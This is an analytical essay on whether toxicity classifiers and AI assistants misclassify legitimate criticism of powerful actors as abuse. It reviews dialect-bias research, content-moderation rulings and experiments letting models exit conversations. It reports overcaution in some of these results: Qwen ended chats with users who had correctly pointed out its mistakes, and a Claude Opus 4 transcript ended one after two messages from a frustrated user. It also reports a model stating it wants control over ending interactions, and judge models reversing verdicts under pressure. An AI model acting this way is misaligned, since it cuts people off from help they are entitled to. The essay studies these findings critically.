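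These studies treat the offensive label as an error, which assumes that the speech was harmless. In *Accounting for Offensive Speech as a Practice of Resistance* (2022), Mark Díaz and colleagues consider speech that really is offensive. Their examples come from queer communities, whose members sometimes offend deliberately to challenge the norms that exclude them. Their model is the Cynics, ancient Greek philosophers who used shamelessness and insult to expose convention. They argue that whether such speech does harm depends on who is speaking to whom and with what effect, and they doubt that language software can always capture those relations.

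If they are right, a perfectly accurate detector of offensiveness could still suppress resistance. But a speaker's membership of a group doesn't settle the matter, and an assistant usually can't verify it. The working test of legitimate criticism avoids part of this problem because it is based on threats and equal standing instead of offence. It would protect the tenant in message A whatever community the tenant belongs to.

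Perspective's scores show how a classifier can go wrong when it ignores those relations. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2021 study of tweets by prominent American drag queens, many of whom insult one another affectionately. Perspective gave many of them higher toxicity scores than white nationalists. They also cite another 2021 study, which tested four models on slurs that group members had reclaimed as terms of solidarity. The models classified only about 18% to 40% of these harmless uses correctly, but they classified harmless profanity almost perfectly. That result is mildly reassuring about swearing for emphasis, but Message A is a harder case because its swear word insults somebody.

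### When people report racism

Few of the messages in the studies above were complaints about how someone had behaved. Cinoo Lee and colleagues (PNAS, 2024) came closer by studying real posts in which users of a neighbourhood social media platform described being targets of racism. Five widely used moderation algorithms, including the latest language models at the time, disproportionately flagged these posts as toxic. Human users also disproportionately flagged them for removal.

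Posts about racism are likely to contain identity terms and to describe or quote hostile behaviour, so they share vocabulary with abuse, which probably explains some of the algorithms' errors. Human users can tell an account of racism from a racist remark, so the fact that they also flagged these posts suggests that some of them objected to the subject. A classifier trained on such flags would learn to flag posts for discussing racism as well as for their vocabulary.

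In a follow-up experiment, Black Americans who witnessed this kind of suppression had a lower opinion of the community and of their place in it. The finding is relevant to Dotson's account because nobody had removed these participants' own words. It does not show that they later wrote less or left things out, which smothering would require.

The researchers also found that reframing the platform's guidelines made participants across the political spectrum less likely to silence posts about discrimination. As in Sap's experiment with dialect, what people were told affected what they flagged. A company could likewise state in its disengagement rule that accounts of mistreatment are welcome even when they are angry.

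Accounts of racism are legitimate criticism as defined here, and Lee's study is the strongest evidence that both people and software sometimes treat such criticism as abuse. But many of the people accused in neighbourhood posts are presumably other residents, who have no particular power. The platform is also public, so users may have flagged posts to protect the neighbourhood's reputation, a motive that would be absent in a private chat with an assistant.

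### Language models as toxicity judges

Developers are now replacing older classifiers with language models, partly because Perspective is shutting down. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service. Jigsaw stopped accepting new requests for access after February and offers no help with migration. Perspective handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, according to Hartmann and colleagues.

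Perspective will still have influence after it closes, because researchers used it to filter language models' training text and to grade the models' answers, and open classifiers trained on Jigsaw's data remain available. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites evidence that automated quality and toxicity filters disproportionately removed African American English, which makes up as little as 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major training datasets. It also cites evidence that reward models, which score possible replies during a language model's training, were on average 4% less accurate on text in the dialect and often scored the standard variety higher. A language model can therefore acquire an older classifier's bias even if its developer never uses that classifier to judge users.

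Dialect bias also persists in the older kind of tool. Ghimire tested toxic-bert, a popular open classifier, and found that its average toxicity score was 1.8 times as high for text in African American English as for text in standard American English. Its average score for "identity hate" was 8.8 times as high. These ratios don't show how many more messages would be wrongly flagged. They also don't establish how much of the gap came from dialect, because the two sets of texts may have differed in content.

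Language models have an advantage in principle because developers can tell them in plain words what counts as abuse. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested whether this helps with reclaimed slurs, using 300 social media posts that each contained one of three slurs, against Black people, gay people and women. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post, assuming its author was also a member. Chance and Chang compared the majority view with the judgments of eight systems, half of them specialised for moderation, and used Perspective as a baseline.

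The systems' agreement with the communities ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 on Cohen's kappa. It was lowest for the slur against Black people, on which nearly every system did worse than chance. Specialised systems did no better as a group than general ones. WildGuard, a specialised system, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful. Its makers designed it for requests to chatbots, so standalone posts may be an unfair test, but a disengagement rule would also operate on requests to chatbots.

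Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt improved some systems and made others worse. ShieldGemma, a Google model, improved the most. When Chance and Chang added a sentence saying that reclaimed language does not violate the policy, its average estimated probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones, so the model had mostly become more lenient towards both. This is a weaker result than Lee's with people, and it suggests that a company can't assume an exemption works just because it is in the assistant's instructions. Anthropic's exemption for "pushback", for example, would need its own test.

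The general-purpose models in that audit were several generations old. Yue and Vance tested newer ones, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and found an error unrelated to identity. They compared the models' verdicts on 1.25 million news comments with the majority view of human raters. Haiku flagged 12% of harmless comments with no second-person words, such as "you", and 51% of those with four or more. A single human rater's rate rose only from 6% to 10%. In one example, Haiku called a comment toxic when it recommended that "you" read an awesome article, but not when it said "they" instead.

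All seven language models the researchers tested had this bias to some degree. Showing Haiku the comment that a reply was answering did not eliminate it. Rewriting the comments in the third person removed two thirds of a false trend that the errors had created.

Critics would seem to be at a disadvantage when they write directly to the body they are criticising, because they address it as "you". Complaint forms are full of sentences like "you promised to send an engineer", and message B uses "you" three times while message A never does. However, Yue and Vance did not find the error in a set of conversations between people and chatbots. The error is therefore more likely to matter where an institution scores letters, forum posts or single messages than in an ordinary chat, and even that is an inference from news comments.

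They also proved that high overall agreement with human raters puts little limit on how errors are distributed. In one comparison, a version of Haiku agreed with people better than Google's Gemma did (0.31 against 0.26 on Cohen's kappa), but its toxicity scores rose in deeper replies while people's ratings fell. If a vendor advertises only an overall accuracy figure, a buyer can't tell whether the errors fall on complainants.

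A language model's verdict can also change under pressure. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, asked nine recent models to judge 100 statements about demographic groups, chosen because models were likely to be uncertain about the statements. When the models had to answer yes or no, they changed their verdicts on 19% of the statements after expressions of mild doubt, 25% after a false claim that other reviewers disagreed, and 69% when another language model argued with them over several turns. Across the study's tasks, most changes led away from the correct answer.

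When an assistant decides for itself whether to leave a conversation, the person it is judging can argue back. This may help a critic who objects to a wrong warning. But if pressure works regardless of who is right, arguing back favors people who are persistent and articulate in a style that persuades the model, and an abusive user may argue as well as a tenant. The study did not test models that were judging their own users.

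Differences between languages seem to be larger than differences between dialects of English. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems, ranging from a keyword list to two current moderation models, on pairs of similar-looking hateful and harmless messages in eleven languages. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system distinguished hateful from harmless messages less well than an individual native speaker did. More capable systems did better in nine languages but remained near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written with Latin letters, so the gap between languages widened. Two of the three researchers work for Tuteliq, which sells safety software, so they have an interest in showing that existing tools fail. The team published the test in enough detail for others to repeat it.

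*Dialectal Toxicity Detection* (2024) separates two questions: whether a model rates a statement the same way in different dialects, and whether its ratings match people's. A model could be consistent across dialects and still flag most angry complaints in all of them.

Bias can also affect a complaint that the assistant never flags. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that six language models preferred standard English continuations even when the preceding text was in African American English. For example, they favoured "I'm going to stay in my room" over "Imma stay in my room". Many tenants would want standard English in a letter to a housing authority. But if a tenant wants their own words on record, for instance in a statement about what an official said to them, an assistant that quietly corrects those words softens the complaint without the tenant's consent.

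### Why dialect bias is not yet bias towards the powerful

These studies support the premise that people are quicker to perceive hostility in some groups than in others, with exceptions such as the study of masked faces. They also show that toxicity classifiers can learn this bias. If angry complaints in African American English receive more false flags than the same complaints in standard English, a disengagement rule based on those flags will suppress more of the complaints in African American English. This could happen even if the rule is not biased about whom the user is criticising.

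Suppression of this kind would tend to favour powerful actors to the extent that the groups whose messages software wrongly flags as hostile also depend more on institutions such as housing authorities and benefit offices, and have fewer other ways to complain. That seems likely in many places, but none of the classifier studies measured it. They scored tweets, comments and posts, and did not check whether false flags stopped anyone from sending a complaint.

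A classifier would be directly biased in favour of the powerful if it gave the same tenant, using the same dialect and the same word "bastards", a higher toxicity score for writing about the housing authority than for writing about the upstairs neighbour. Classifiers could just as well err in the opposite direction if their training data contained many harmless insults to governments and few to neighbours. The experiments with identity terms and dialect cannot distinguish these possibilities because they varied the speaker or the group mentioned, but never the power of the target.

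## Whether attacks on the powerful are mistaken for abuse

Besides showing bias over dialect and identity, a detector may score harsh criticism of an official or a company as abuse, whoever wrote it. To look for this error, researchers have compared detectors' flags with human judgements of posts about AI and messages to politicians. In most of these comparisons, people rejected between a quarter and a half of the flags. These figures leave out some legitimate criticism, because annotators in some studies had to count rude criticism as abuse.

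### How annotation rules treat rude criticism

Burke-Moore, Williams and Bright (2024), in *Journalists are most likely to receive abuse*, analysed 45.5 million tweets sent to 4,602 British members of parliament (MPs), footballers and journalists between 2021 and 2023. Annotators labelled several thousand tweets for each group as abusive, critical, neutral or positive, and the researchers trained language models on the labels. A tweet was abusive if it threatened, insulted, dehumanised, mocked or belittled a person or their identity. It was critical if it made a substantive criticism, for example of someone's behaviour. The researchers reminded annotators in the instructions that criticism is not "soft abuse".

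Swearing alone did not make a tweet abusive. In one model answer, a tweet asking "how the fucking hell" a tackle had not earned a red card counted as critical. The guidance on insults was less consistent. Legitimate criticism was not supposed to contain "aggressive and insulting language", yet another model answer classed a tweet about "that idiot leader we got" as critical because criticism dominated its tone. The ban on insulting language would make message A abusive, since the tenant calls the people at the housing authority bastards, but the "idiot leader" example suggests that the message is critical, since most of it is about the heating.

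The annotators seem to have had the same difficulty. Burke-Moore and colleagues report no agreement coefficient, but they found that annotators disagreed more over tweets the majority labelled critical or abusive than over the rest. Crowdworkers disagreed so much over the tweets to footballers that the team used 23 annotators, chosen more carefully, for the tweets to MPs and journalists.

*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study of arguments about AI on Reddit, took a stricter approach. It used Perspective's definition of a toxic comment, but added that criticism of AI systems or companies was not toxic unless it became rude or insulting. In its codebook, a complaint that ChatGPT fails at arithmetic a school pupil could do is not toxic, but a comment calling Google a "shameless corporation" for exploiting an endangered animal to promote a wasteful AI product is toxic.

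The post about Google criticizes a company's conduct, threatens nobody and denies nobody equal standing, so it passes the working test of legitimate criticism. Message B ("You people are thieves") also passes, but it would probably count as toxic under the codebook for the same reason as the Google post. The toxic label also covers a post saying that people who promote AI deserve to die. A product that acts on the label alone would treat all three the same way.

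A detector's measured error rate depends on how the test messages are labeled. If annotators have to label message B toxic, a detector that flags it is counted as correct. A company could therefore use a detector with a perfect score and still end conversations with angry novelists.

### How often people reject the flags

Three members of Zhang's team labelled 766 Reddit posts, 112 as toxic and 654 as non-toxic. About half the posts came from communities devoted to supporting, opposing or debating AI, and the rest from general AI forums. The team then tested eight language models against these labels. GPT-5.4-mini agreed most closely with the labels, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.72.

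The model wrongly flagged 32 of the 654 non-toxic posts as toxic, or about 5%. The largest group of errors, 13 posts, used profanity or strong words to criticise AI products or companies. Another nine disagreed with the opposing side without insulting anyone, and three reported harassment by the other side. The model made these errors despite an instruction in its prompt to treat strong criticism as non-toxic by default.

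Thirteen posts are too few to support a firm estimate. Zhang and colleagues also do not report how many harmless posts criticised AI companies just as strongly without being flagged. If the sample held 130 strongly worded but harmless criticisms, the model wrongly flagged 10% of them, but if it held 26, the model wrongly flagged half. The overall rate of 5% is compatible with either.

The share of flags that are wrong also depends on how common toxic posts are. In the general forums, the annotators found only 7 toxic posts among 384. The model caught five of these but also flagged seven harmless posts, so 7 of its 12 flags were wrong. In the more hostile communities, 25 of its 108 flags were wrong. Ordinary conversations with an assistant probably resemble the general forums more closely. The choice of model also matters. Given the same instructions, GPT-5-mini caught 98% of the toxic posts,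 but about half of its flags were wrong, and it flagged roughly one harmless post in six.

The British models made similar errors on tweets to politicians. When Burke-Moore and colleagues tested them, 29% of the flags on tweets to male MPs were wrong, as were 33% on tweets to female MPs. If the error rate for men held across the whole collection, about 620,000 of the 2.1 million tweets that the model counted as abuse of male MPs were not abusive. The team merged the critical, neutral and positive labels before training, so the results don't show how many of the wrongly flagged tweets were criticism. Criticism is a likely source of the errors, since the annotators often disagreed about it.

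Perspective did worse in New Zealand. *#ContextMatters* (Comer, Work and colleagues, 2021) describes a Twitter bot that sent women candidates an encouraging message whenever a tweet about them scored above 0.9 for toxicity. During the 2020 election, 4,575 tweets passed that threshold. Three reviewers checked a random sample of 355 and judged 171 (48%) not toxic.

The team published some tweets that at least two reviewers had considered harmless. One tagged the prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, and read, "Finally these idiots have a plan ... After how many months?" Another told Ardern and a colleague to "fuck off" and promised, in capital letters, a revolt against lockdowns and masks. Both are rude comments about what the government was doing. Other tweets on the list insulted fellow users or a rival party's supporters, so the 48% is not the share of flags that fell on criticism of politicians.

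The 48% is also uncertain. The reviewers were told to call a tweet toxic only if they were quite certain, which would have increased the number of rejections. They also agreed only modestly, scoring 0.22 on Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement among more than two people, for the 55 tweets that all three read. Another group of reviewers could easily have produced a different figure.

The same classifier looked much better in an American study. Hua, Naaman and Ristenpart (2020), in *Characterizing Twitter Users Who Engage in Adversarial Interactions against Political Candidates*, collected 1.2 million replies to 756 candidates for the US House of Representatives in 2018. They sampled replies from very active users, and two people coded each reply. Of the replies that the classifier had scored above 0.7, both coders called more than 75% uncivil, and at least one coder called nearly all of them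 uncivil.

The coders in this study could see the candidate's original tweet, which may have helped, but the main difference is probably that they were asked whether a reply was uncivil. Someone can find "these idiots" uncivil without finding it toxic. Hua and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that a person may use foul language without meaning to hurt anybody. They also regard negative but civil replies, such as attacks on a candidate's policies, as necessary to democratic discussion. Their result is good evidence that Perspective could recognise rudeness to politicians, but we can infer little from it about how many of the rude replies were legitimate criticism.

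### Whether detectors get the target right

A rule that covers only abuse of the assistant, as Anthropic's does, also depends on identifying whom the user is attacking. Zhang's team tested this by having people and the model name one main target for each toxic post. The options were AI systems, AI companies, people who support AI, people who oppose it, platforms and other institutions, and unclear or mixed cases.

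GPT-5.4-mini and the human annotators both labeled 88 posts toxic, but they chose different targets for 30 of them (34%). Of these disagreements, 17 involved the category for institutions or for unclear cases. Five were between AI systems or companies and the people who support them, and three were between an AI system and an AI company. The other five were between AI's supporters and its opponents, usually because the post described one side while attacking the other.

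Confusing the system with the company would hurt the writer of message B, whose "you people" could refer to either. Three cases are far too few to show how common this mistake is. The 17 cases might be more relevant to message A, because a housing authority is an institution, but the study doesn't separate attacks on institutions from posts with no clear target.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that the main difficulty was telling strong criticism from toxicity, since the model had reversed the two sides in only 5 of the 88 posts. The wrong flags on criticism of AI companies support this conclusion. But whatever the cause, disagreement over a third of the targets is a serious problem for a rule that depends on the target.

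The sample is small, so the true rate of disagreement could plausibly be between about 25% and 44%. It may also vary widely from place to place. In a separate check of 373 posts that the model flagged in general AI forums, people and the model agreed on the target in 95.1% of the posts that both called toxic. About two thirds of the toxic posts in those forums attacked AI systems or companies, so the target was probably easier to identify. The target may be harder to identify than in either kind of post when a user swears at an assistant about the company behind it, and the study included no such conversations.

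Detectors sometimes flag criticism of powerful actors as abuse, but these studies don't show whether they do so more often than with criticism of ordinary people. None of the studies kept the wording fixed while changing the target's power. Reddit posts attacking AI companies differ from posts attacking ordinary users in vocabulary and tone as well as target, and the studies of politicians had no comparable set of insults to private citizens.

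### A chant against Colombia's president

Human moderators also remove criticism of the powerful. *Colombia protests* is a ruling by the Oversight Board, which can overrule Meta on individual Facebook and Instagram posts. The case concerns a 22-second video of a march, which a regional news outlet shared on its Facebook page in May 2021, during widespread protests against the Colombian government. The protesters sang about a proposed tax reform, called President Iván Duque a son of a bitch, and told him to stop behaving on television like a "fag", Facebook's translation of a Spanish word on its list of banned slurs.

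The post got about 19,000 views, and fewer than five people reported it. Facebook removed it after human review and upheld the removal on appeal after a second human review. The page's administrator, a local journalist, said the removal had also led to penalties on the account. *Colombian Protest Video* gives hate speech as the reason for the removal, and the company's explanation to the Board concerned only the slur, not the insult calling the president a son of a bitch.

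Facebook told the Oversight Board that its ban on slurs had no exception for political leaders. It could have left the video up as newsworthy only if the first moderators had referred it to the company's policy team. They did not refer it, and Facebook had never published its criteria for such referrals.

The Board accepted that the word was a slur and that no exception in the hate speech rule applied. Experts and members of the public said Colombians also use the word to mean "dude" or "idiot", but the Board thought that even casual use could harm gay people. It still ordered Facebook to restore the post, without endorsing the language, because the protesters had used the slur once in a chant that mainly criticised the president. The protest also came at an important moment in the country's politics, when other outlets for political expression were limited. The Board recommended that Facebook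 publish examples from its list of slurs and clear criteria for referring protest videos to the policy team.

The video resembles the tenant's complaint that uses a slur for a housing officer, but Facebook had a harder choice than an assistant would. Facebook had to keep or remove the whole video, and its ordinary rule required removal, whereas an assistant can leave out just the slur.

### A slogan against Iran's supreme leader

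The Iranian case was about a supposed threat. In July 2022, a user posted a cartoon in a public Facebook group that supported freedom for Iran. It showed the supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, with a beard that formed a fist around a chained and blindfolded woman. The caption said "marg bar" the "anti-women Islamic government" and its "filthy leader Khamenei". "Marg bar" literally means "death to", but Iranian protesters often use it to mean "down with".

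According to the Oversight Board's *Iran protest slogan*, another user reported the post as hate speech, and a moderator removed it under Meta's rule against threats of death or serious violence. Meta recorded a strike against the author. It also barred them from creating content on Facebook for seven days and from posting or commenting in groups for 30, but told them only about the seven-day restriction. The author appealed within hours, but Meta's automated system closed the appeal without anybody reading it.

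Meta reconsidered only after the Board took up the case. In August it restored the post as newsworthy but maintained that the slogan broke its rule. By then both of the author's restrictions had expired, and the author had missed the National Day of Hijab and Chastity, an official celebration that critics of Iran's compulsory hijab laws use for protest.

JURIST's *Meta restores post about Iran supreme leader* (2023) reported the Board's January 2023 decision. The Board found that the slogan was political rhetoric in this context and not a credible threat, so the post had never broken the rule and did not need an exception. This reasoning affected many other people because protesters were using the slogan widely and Meta rarely granted the exception. It had granted 68 worldwide in the year to June 2022.

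The Oversight Board refused to set a general rule for "death to". It said that "marg bar Salman Rushdie" was not equivalent to the same slogan aimed at Khamenei, because the novelist was the subject of a fatwa and had recently survived attempts on his life. It also distinguished the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021, where politicians were plainly in danger and English speakers would not normally use such words as rhetoric. The Rushdie comparison changes the target while keeping the wording the same, but it is a legal judgement, not an experiment. The deciding factor was the danger to the person named. Khamenei's office also mattered, since the Board considered heads of state legitimate subjects of criticism and opposition.

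The Board noted that the moderator's removal of the post followed Meta's internal guidance, which differed from the published rule. Meta needed to change the guidance, because more careful moderators following it would still have removed the post. The Board recommended that Meta tell reviewers the slogan was acceptable in the context of the Iranian protests, and that it improve the system that closed appeals.

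Missing context caused a later error in Argentina. In January 2025, days before protests against President Javier Milei, a user posted a political poem on Instagram as a series of images. Meta wrongly removed it after moderators assessed only one image, which contained slurs. The Oversight Board recommended that moderators see the whole series before deciding. A classifier that scores each message to an assistant separately has the same weakness, since the insult may be in one message and the grievance in another.

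These cases show that enforcing rules about slurs and threats can remove criticism of presidents and supreme leaders even when nobody intends to protect them. They don't show how often this happens, because the Board hears only a few selected appeals. Research the Board commissioned found 400 public Facebook posts and 1,046 Instagram posts between July and October 2022 with a hashtag accusing Meta of blocking Iranian protests. These figures count complaints, and some of the removals behind them may have been justified.

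### The abuse that politicians receive

A company could avoid such errors by excusing every attack on an official, but it would then miss a lot of real abuse. Burke-Moore and colleagues used a model that classed 11.4% of tweets to male MPs and 9.4% of tweets to female MPs as abusive. Over 14 months, 99.5% of the MPs on Twitter received at least one such tweet. Half of the abuse sent to male MPs went to about 2% of them.

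The researchers' definition of abuse covers mockery as well as threats, and they did not measure severity. They acknowledge that much of what they counted could be seen as excessively profane criticism. About 15.6% of MPs received at least a third of their abuse on a single day, perhaps in response to something the MP had said or done. Such a surge may include a good deal of anger at a decision as well as harassment.

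The evidence on whether women receive more abuse is mixed. Comer and colleagues cite an analysis of the 2020 US congressional races in which female Democrats received ten times as many abusive Facebook comments as male Democrats. In Britain, Burke-Moore's team found that male MPs received 26% more abusive tweets than female MPs, after adjusting for followers, activity and the total number of tweets received. But in testing, the team's model for detecting abuse missed 44% of the abusive tweets to women and 35% of those to men. If its error rates across the whole collection were the same as in the test, correcting for missed and wrongly flagged tweets would shrink the gap between men and women in the share of tweets that were abusive from 2 percentage points to about 1.2.

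Detectors can easily miss sexist contempt because it often contains no rude words. Jacinda Ardern's critics called her "Cindy" to belittle her, and only 24 of the 685 tweets containing the name scored above 0.9 on Perspective. Of another 471 tweets that called the Canadian environment minister, Catherine McKenna, "Climate Barbie", again only 24 scored above 0.9. The phrase by itself scored 0.06.

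Comer and colleagues count all the remaining tweets as potentially hateful tweets that went undetected, which may go too far. One tweet told a minister, whom it called "Climate Barbie", that she had no chance of keeping "another big promise". A minister's promises are a proper subject for criticism, and the tweet could have made the same prediction without the nickname. The nickname is harder to defend, since it mocks her as a woman and has nothing to do with her record. A detector tuned to catch it would need to avoid flagging the criticism that came with it.

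Abuse can also suppress political speech. Hua and colleagues cite reports that online harassment has led some politicians to avoid conversations with the public and others to stop seeking office. The organisation behind the New Zealand bot said that nearly every woman it spoke to about standing for election had hesitated because of online abuse. That account is anecdotal, but it gives a company that cares about democratic debate a reason to take abuse of officials seriously.

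Repetition and relevance may help separate harassment from criticism. Hua and colleagues found that 0.3% of the users in their study, about 1,000 people, wrote 10% of the replies that scored as hostile. Compared with other very active users, these people made more personal attacks and were more likely to ignore what the candidate had said. A rule triggered only by persistent hostility would apply to them but not to someone who swears once about a tax or a lockdown. It would still miss a single serious threat, so threats need separate treatment.

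The abuse in these studies was visible to politicians or to other people reading their accounts. A person who calls a minister an idiot in a private chat with an assistant has not sent the minister anything. The evidence of harm to politicians is therefore a good reason for an assistant to refuse to write a threat or a series of sexist messages to a minister, but a much weaker reason to end the conversation with someone who is angry at a minister.

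## How often assistants walk away, and from whom

A model that mistakes criticism for abuse suppresses it only if it acts on the mistake, for example by leaving the conversation. The best evidence on leaving comes from Ensign and colleagues, who gave language models the option to leave real conversations and recorded when they used it. The study was not about critics, and a large share of the exits involved sexual content. But some of the messages that prompted models to leave resemble what people write when they complain.

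### Three ways out of a conversation

The researchers used two collections of chats. WildChat holds a million conversations, 409,938 of them in English, that people shared in exchange for free access to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. ShareGPT holds about 95,000 ChatGPT conversations that people shared on a website. To save money, the researchers used a quarter of WildChat. For each conversation, they had a model other than the original one reply to every user message after reading everything before it. If the model chose to leave at any point, they counted the whole conversation as a bail.

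The model could leave by calling a tool, printing a set phrase or answering a question inserted after each reply. It could use the tool or the phrase if it "would prefer to switch to a new interaction". The question was a well-being check, which the model answered with one symbol to continue or another to leave. It could choose to leave if it had "felt disrespected, upset, uncomfortable" or simply wanted a change. In every version, the researchers told the model that its choice would not affect the current conversation.

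These designs could push the rates up or down. A check that mentions disrespect may make a model more likely to find it. The instructions about the tool and the phrase appear only at the start, so they may have less influence later in long chats, where Zeng and colleagues found more hostility. The order of the options can also matter. Hermes-3-Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, left in 59% of trials on neutral prompts when the option to leave came first, and in 11% when the option to continue came first. It was an outlier, but other models also favoured one position or the other.

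### Correcting the raw rates

The researchers ran the test on three freely downloadable models, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-2b and GLM-4-32B. The models left between 0.28% and 32% of conversations, depending on the model, the exit method and the collection. The researchers think these rates are too high for two reasons.

False bails, in which Qwen had misunderstood the well-being check, made up 22% of its exits. Sometimes a user had asked for a summary but forgotten to attach the document, and Qwen asked for the missing text and then mistook the check for it. The researchers tried asking Qwen to confirm that it wanted to leave, but this caught only 3 of the 1,852 false bails, or 166 when Qwen reasoned before answering. A product that relied on a model like this to double-check its own exits would have missed more than 90% of these mistakes.

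The other reason is that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the assistant's side of the transcripts. Using a separate set of test prompts, the researchers compared how often models left after their own replies and after GPT replies. The GPT replies raised the exit rate, in some cases to about four times its normal level. GPT-4 often gave the same stock refusal, and other models tended to leave after reading it. But GPT-3.5's replies were more varied and had a similar effect, so the researchers cannot fully explain the increase.

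With both corrections, the models would leave an estimated 0.06% to 7% of real conversations, or between one in 1,700 and one in 14. The highest raw rate was 32%. Removing 22% of that leaves 25%, and dividing by four gives about 6%, close to the published 7%.

The corrected range is probably closer to a minimum than to a best estimate. The 22% comes from one model and applies only to the well-being check, and four is the largest inflation the researchers observed, not the typical one. The range is also too wide to be much use for judging any particular assistant.

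### What the models left over

To find out why models leave, the researchers examined all 8,319 of Qwen's exits from WildChat conversations. They used software to group the conversations and read Qwen's notes explaining its choices. The conversations that models left included 3,614 with sexual content and 728 about fish dying from farts, the latter probably all from one user. The resulting taxonomy lists kinds of situations that can lead to an exit, but it doesn't show how common each would be among ordinary users.

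The most worrying category for critics is users who tell the model it is wrong. Some of these users were wrong themselves, insisting for example that two and two make three, but others were right. In some of those cases Qwen accepted the correction and then ended the conversation. In its notes, it said it could no longer be trusted to give accurate information and described leaving as a way to stop the user relying on its mistakes. The researchers point out that such explanations are unreliable, but Qwen still left, whatever the reason. A tenant who politely pointed out that the assistant had cited the wrong housing law could lose the conversation as a result.

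Emotional intensity also triggered exits, including those over capital letters and writer's block and some over mental health concerns. Qwen's notes described the emotion as difficult to handle, even when the subject was not sensitive. A tenant who has spent five weeks in a cold flat may well mention being unable to cope.

The taxonomy also includes sensitive political topics, and its example is a question about what happened in Tiananmen Square. Alibaba, a Chinese company, develops Qwen, so this exit may reflect restrictions on Chinese models rather than a general reluctance to discuss politics.

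The category "accusation of developer abuse" comes closer to message B, the author's attack on the assistant's maker. In the sample message, a user tells the model that it is clearly drained and accuses the company of negligence. The complaint is about how the company treats the model, not how it treats novelists, but it still criticizes an AI company's conduct. Other categories cover users who repeat a request after the model has refused it and users who want legal documents, such as a prenuptial agreement. Someone who kept asking for a legal letter to a landlord could fit both.

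### Why the rates may not apply to current products

Ensign and colleagues also built BailBench, a set of 1,630 test prompts in 163 categories, and ran it on many more models. The median exit rate was 1.7% for OpenAI's models, 2.2% for Anthropic's and 3.9% for freely downloadable ones. These are the study's only rates for the big commercial developers, but they provide almost no evidence of how often assistants leave critics. About 90% of the prompts are harmful requests, such as asking how to hide unfair terms in a loan contract. Each prompt is a single message, so the benchmark doesn't test users who become abusive or keep repeating a request. A model could score 0% and still leave angry tenants in longer conversations. The researchers also left out sensitive political content.

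The rates from real conversations have different limits because the three models are small and old by current standards, and none was instructed to stay unless the situation was extreme. Claude Opus 4 was, and the text that Ensign and colleagues cite also required the explicit warning that Anthropic's announcement did not mention. Such instructions should lower the exit rate considerably, though the researchers note that a last-resort rule may also prevent some justified exits.

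The scripted test by Guey and colleagues covered recent models, which differed as widely as the older ones did. Gemini 3.1 Pro often ended the conversation, while four others never did. But the scripted users insulted only the assistant, and neither experiment measured how often a model leaves someone who is angry at a government or a company.

### What Anthropic's system cards report

Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, which reports the company's tests of the model, describes an experiment in which another Claude model played 850 users in 18 categories. Opus 4 could end a conversation at any time, and Anthropic calculated how often it did so before the seventh turn.

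Opus 4 was most likely to leave users who wanted harmful content, private information or sexual role-play. It was least likely to leave those who wanted help with code, an explanation of a concept or legal advice. The legal advice result is reassuring for the tenant in message A, whose request is similar. It also differs from Qwen's behaviour, which is another reason not to generalise from Qwen's exits to Claude's.

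A sample transcript is less reassuring. The simulated user asks why Claude gave such a stupid answer and whether it is completely worthless at its job. Opus 4 apologises, says it can see no earlier conversation, and asks what the question was. When the user replies with more insults, Opus 4 repeats its offer of help, says that continuing this way would not be productive, and ends the chat. The card describes the exchange as representative of how Opus 4 ended conversations with abusive users.

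Claude left after two messages, the first of which was a complaint about a bad answer. A real user could easily write that message after opening a new chat without realising that Claude could no longer see the old one. The later instructions to try redirection many times and give a warning would probably have prevented such a quick exit. The transcript therefore shows what one model was inclined to do when it could leave freely, and how much the restrictions have to change that behaviour.

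Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of the same model, reports an automated analysis of about 20,000 Claude.ai conversations. The model expressed negative emotion in 1.5% of them. User abuse accounted for 8.1% of those conversations, and the model's own failures accounted for 90.3%. These failures included fabricated information, flawed work, broken agreements and repeated errors that the user had to correct, which alone made up 32.3%.

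Those shares correspond to about 24 conversations with abusive users and about 270 in which the model had failed at a task. A rule that let an assistant leave whenever it seemed distressed would therefore apply mostly to users whose tasks it had failed. Anthropic's rule depends on abuse instead, which protects these users as long as Claude can tell a frustrated correction from an attack. That is hardest when someone is correcting the same error for the fourth time and has stopped being polite.

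The cards also report the models' stated preferences. Sherwood News quoted Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5, released in June 2026, "wishes to be able to end interactions with abusive users". According to Anthropic, the model described this as a minimal form of control, not as relief from distress. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic set up hypothetical trades between being more useful to people and changes that might benefit the model, such as being able to end conversations. The model chose the change for itself in 25% of these trades. When the trade was against preventing harm to people, it almost never chose the change if the harm was worse than a brief annoyance.

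These answers suggest that the model would not readily end a conversation with a user who stood to lose something important. But they are stated preferences about a whole list of changes, and they often included the caveat that training might have shaped them. A count by topic of the live conversations that Claude ended would be far more informative.

### Whether rude users get worse answers

An assistant that stays in the conversation may still help a rude user less. Researchers have tested this by asking models the same exam-style questions in different tones and comparing the accuracy of the answers, with conflicting results.

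Dobariya and Kumar (2025), in *Mind Your Tone*, found that GPT-4o answered questions more accurately when the prompts were rude. They wrote 50 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, science and history and put each into five tones. The model answered 80.8% correctly when the prompts were very polite and 84.8% when they were very rude, a difference equivalent to two questions out of 50.

*Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) found the opposite in 27 of 36 comparisons across GPT, Gemini and Llama models, with lower accuracy for very rude prompts than for neutral or very polite ones. The effect was small even where it was statistically significant. On philosophy questions, the GPT model scored about 3 percentage points lower with very rude prompts than with neutral ones, and about 2 points lower with very polite ones. Llama lost about 2 points on professional law when the prompts were very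 rude. Gemini's accuracy hardly changed.

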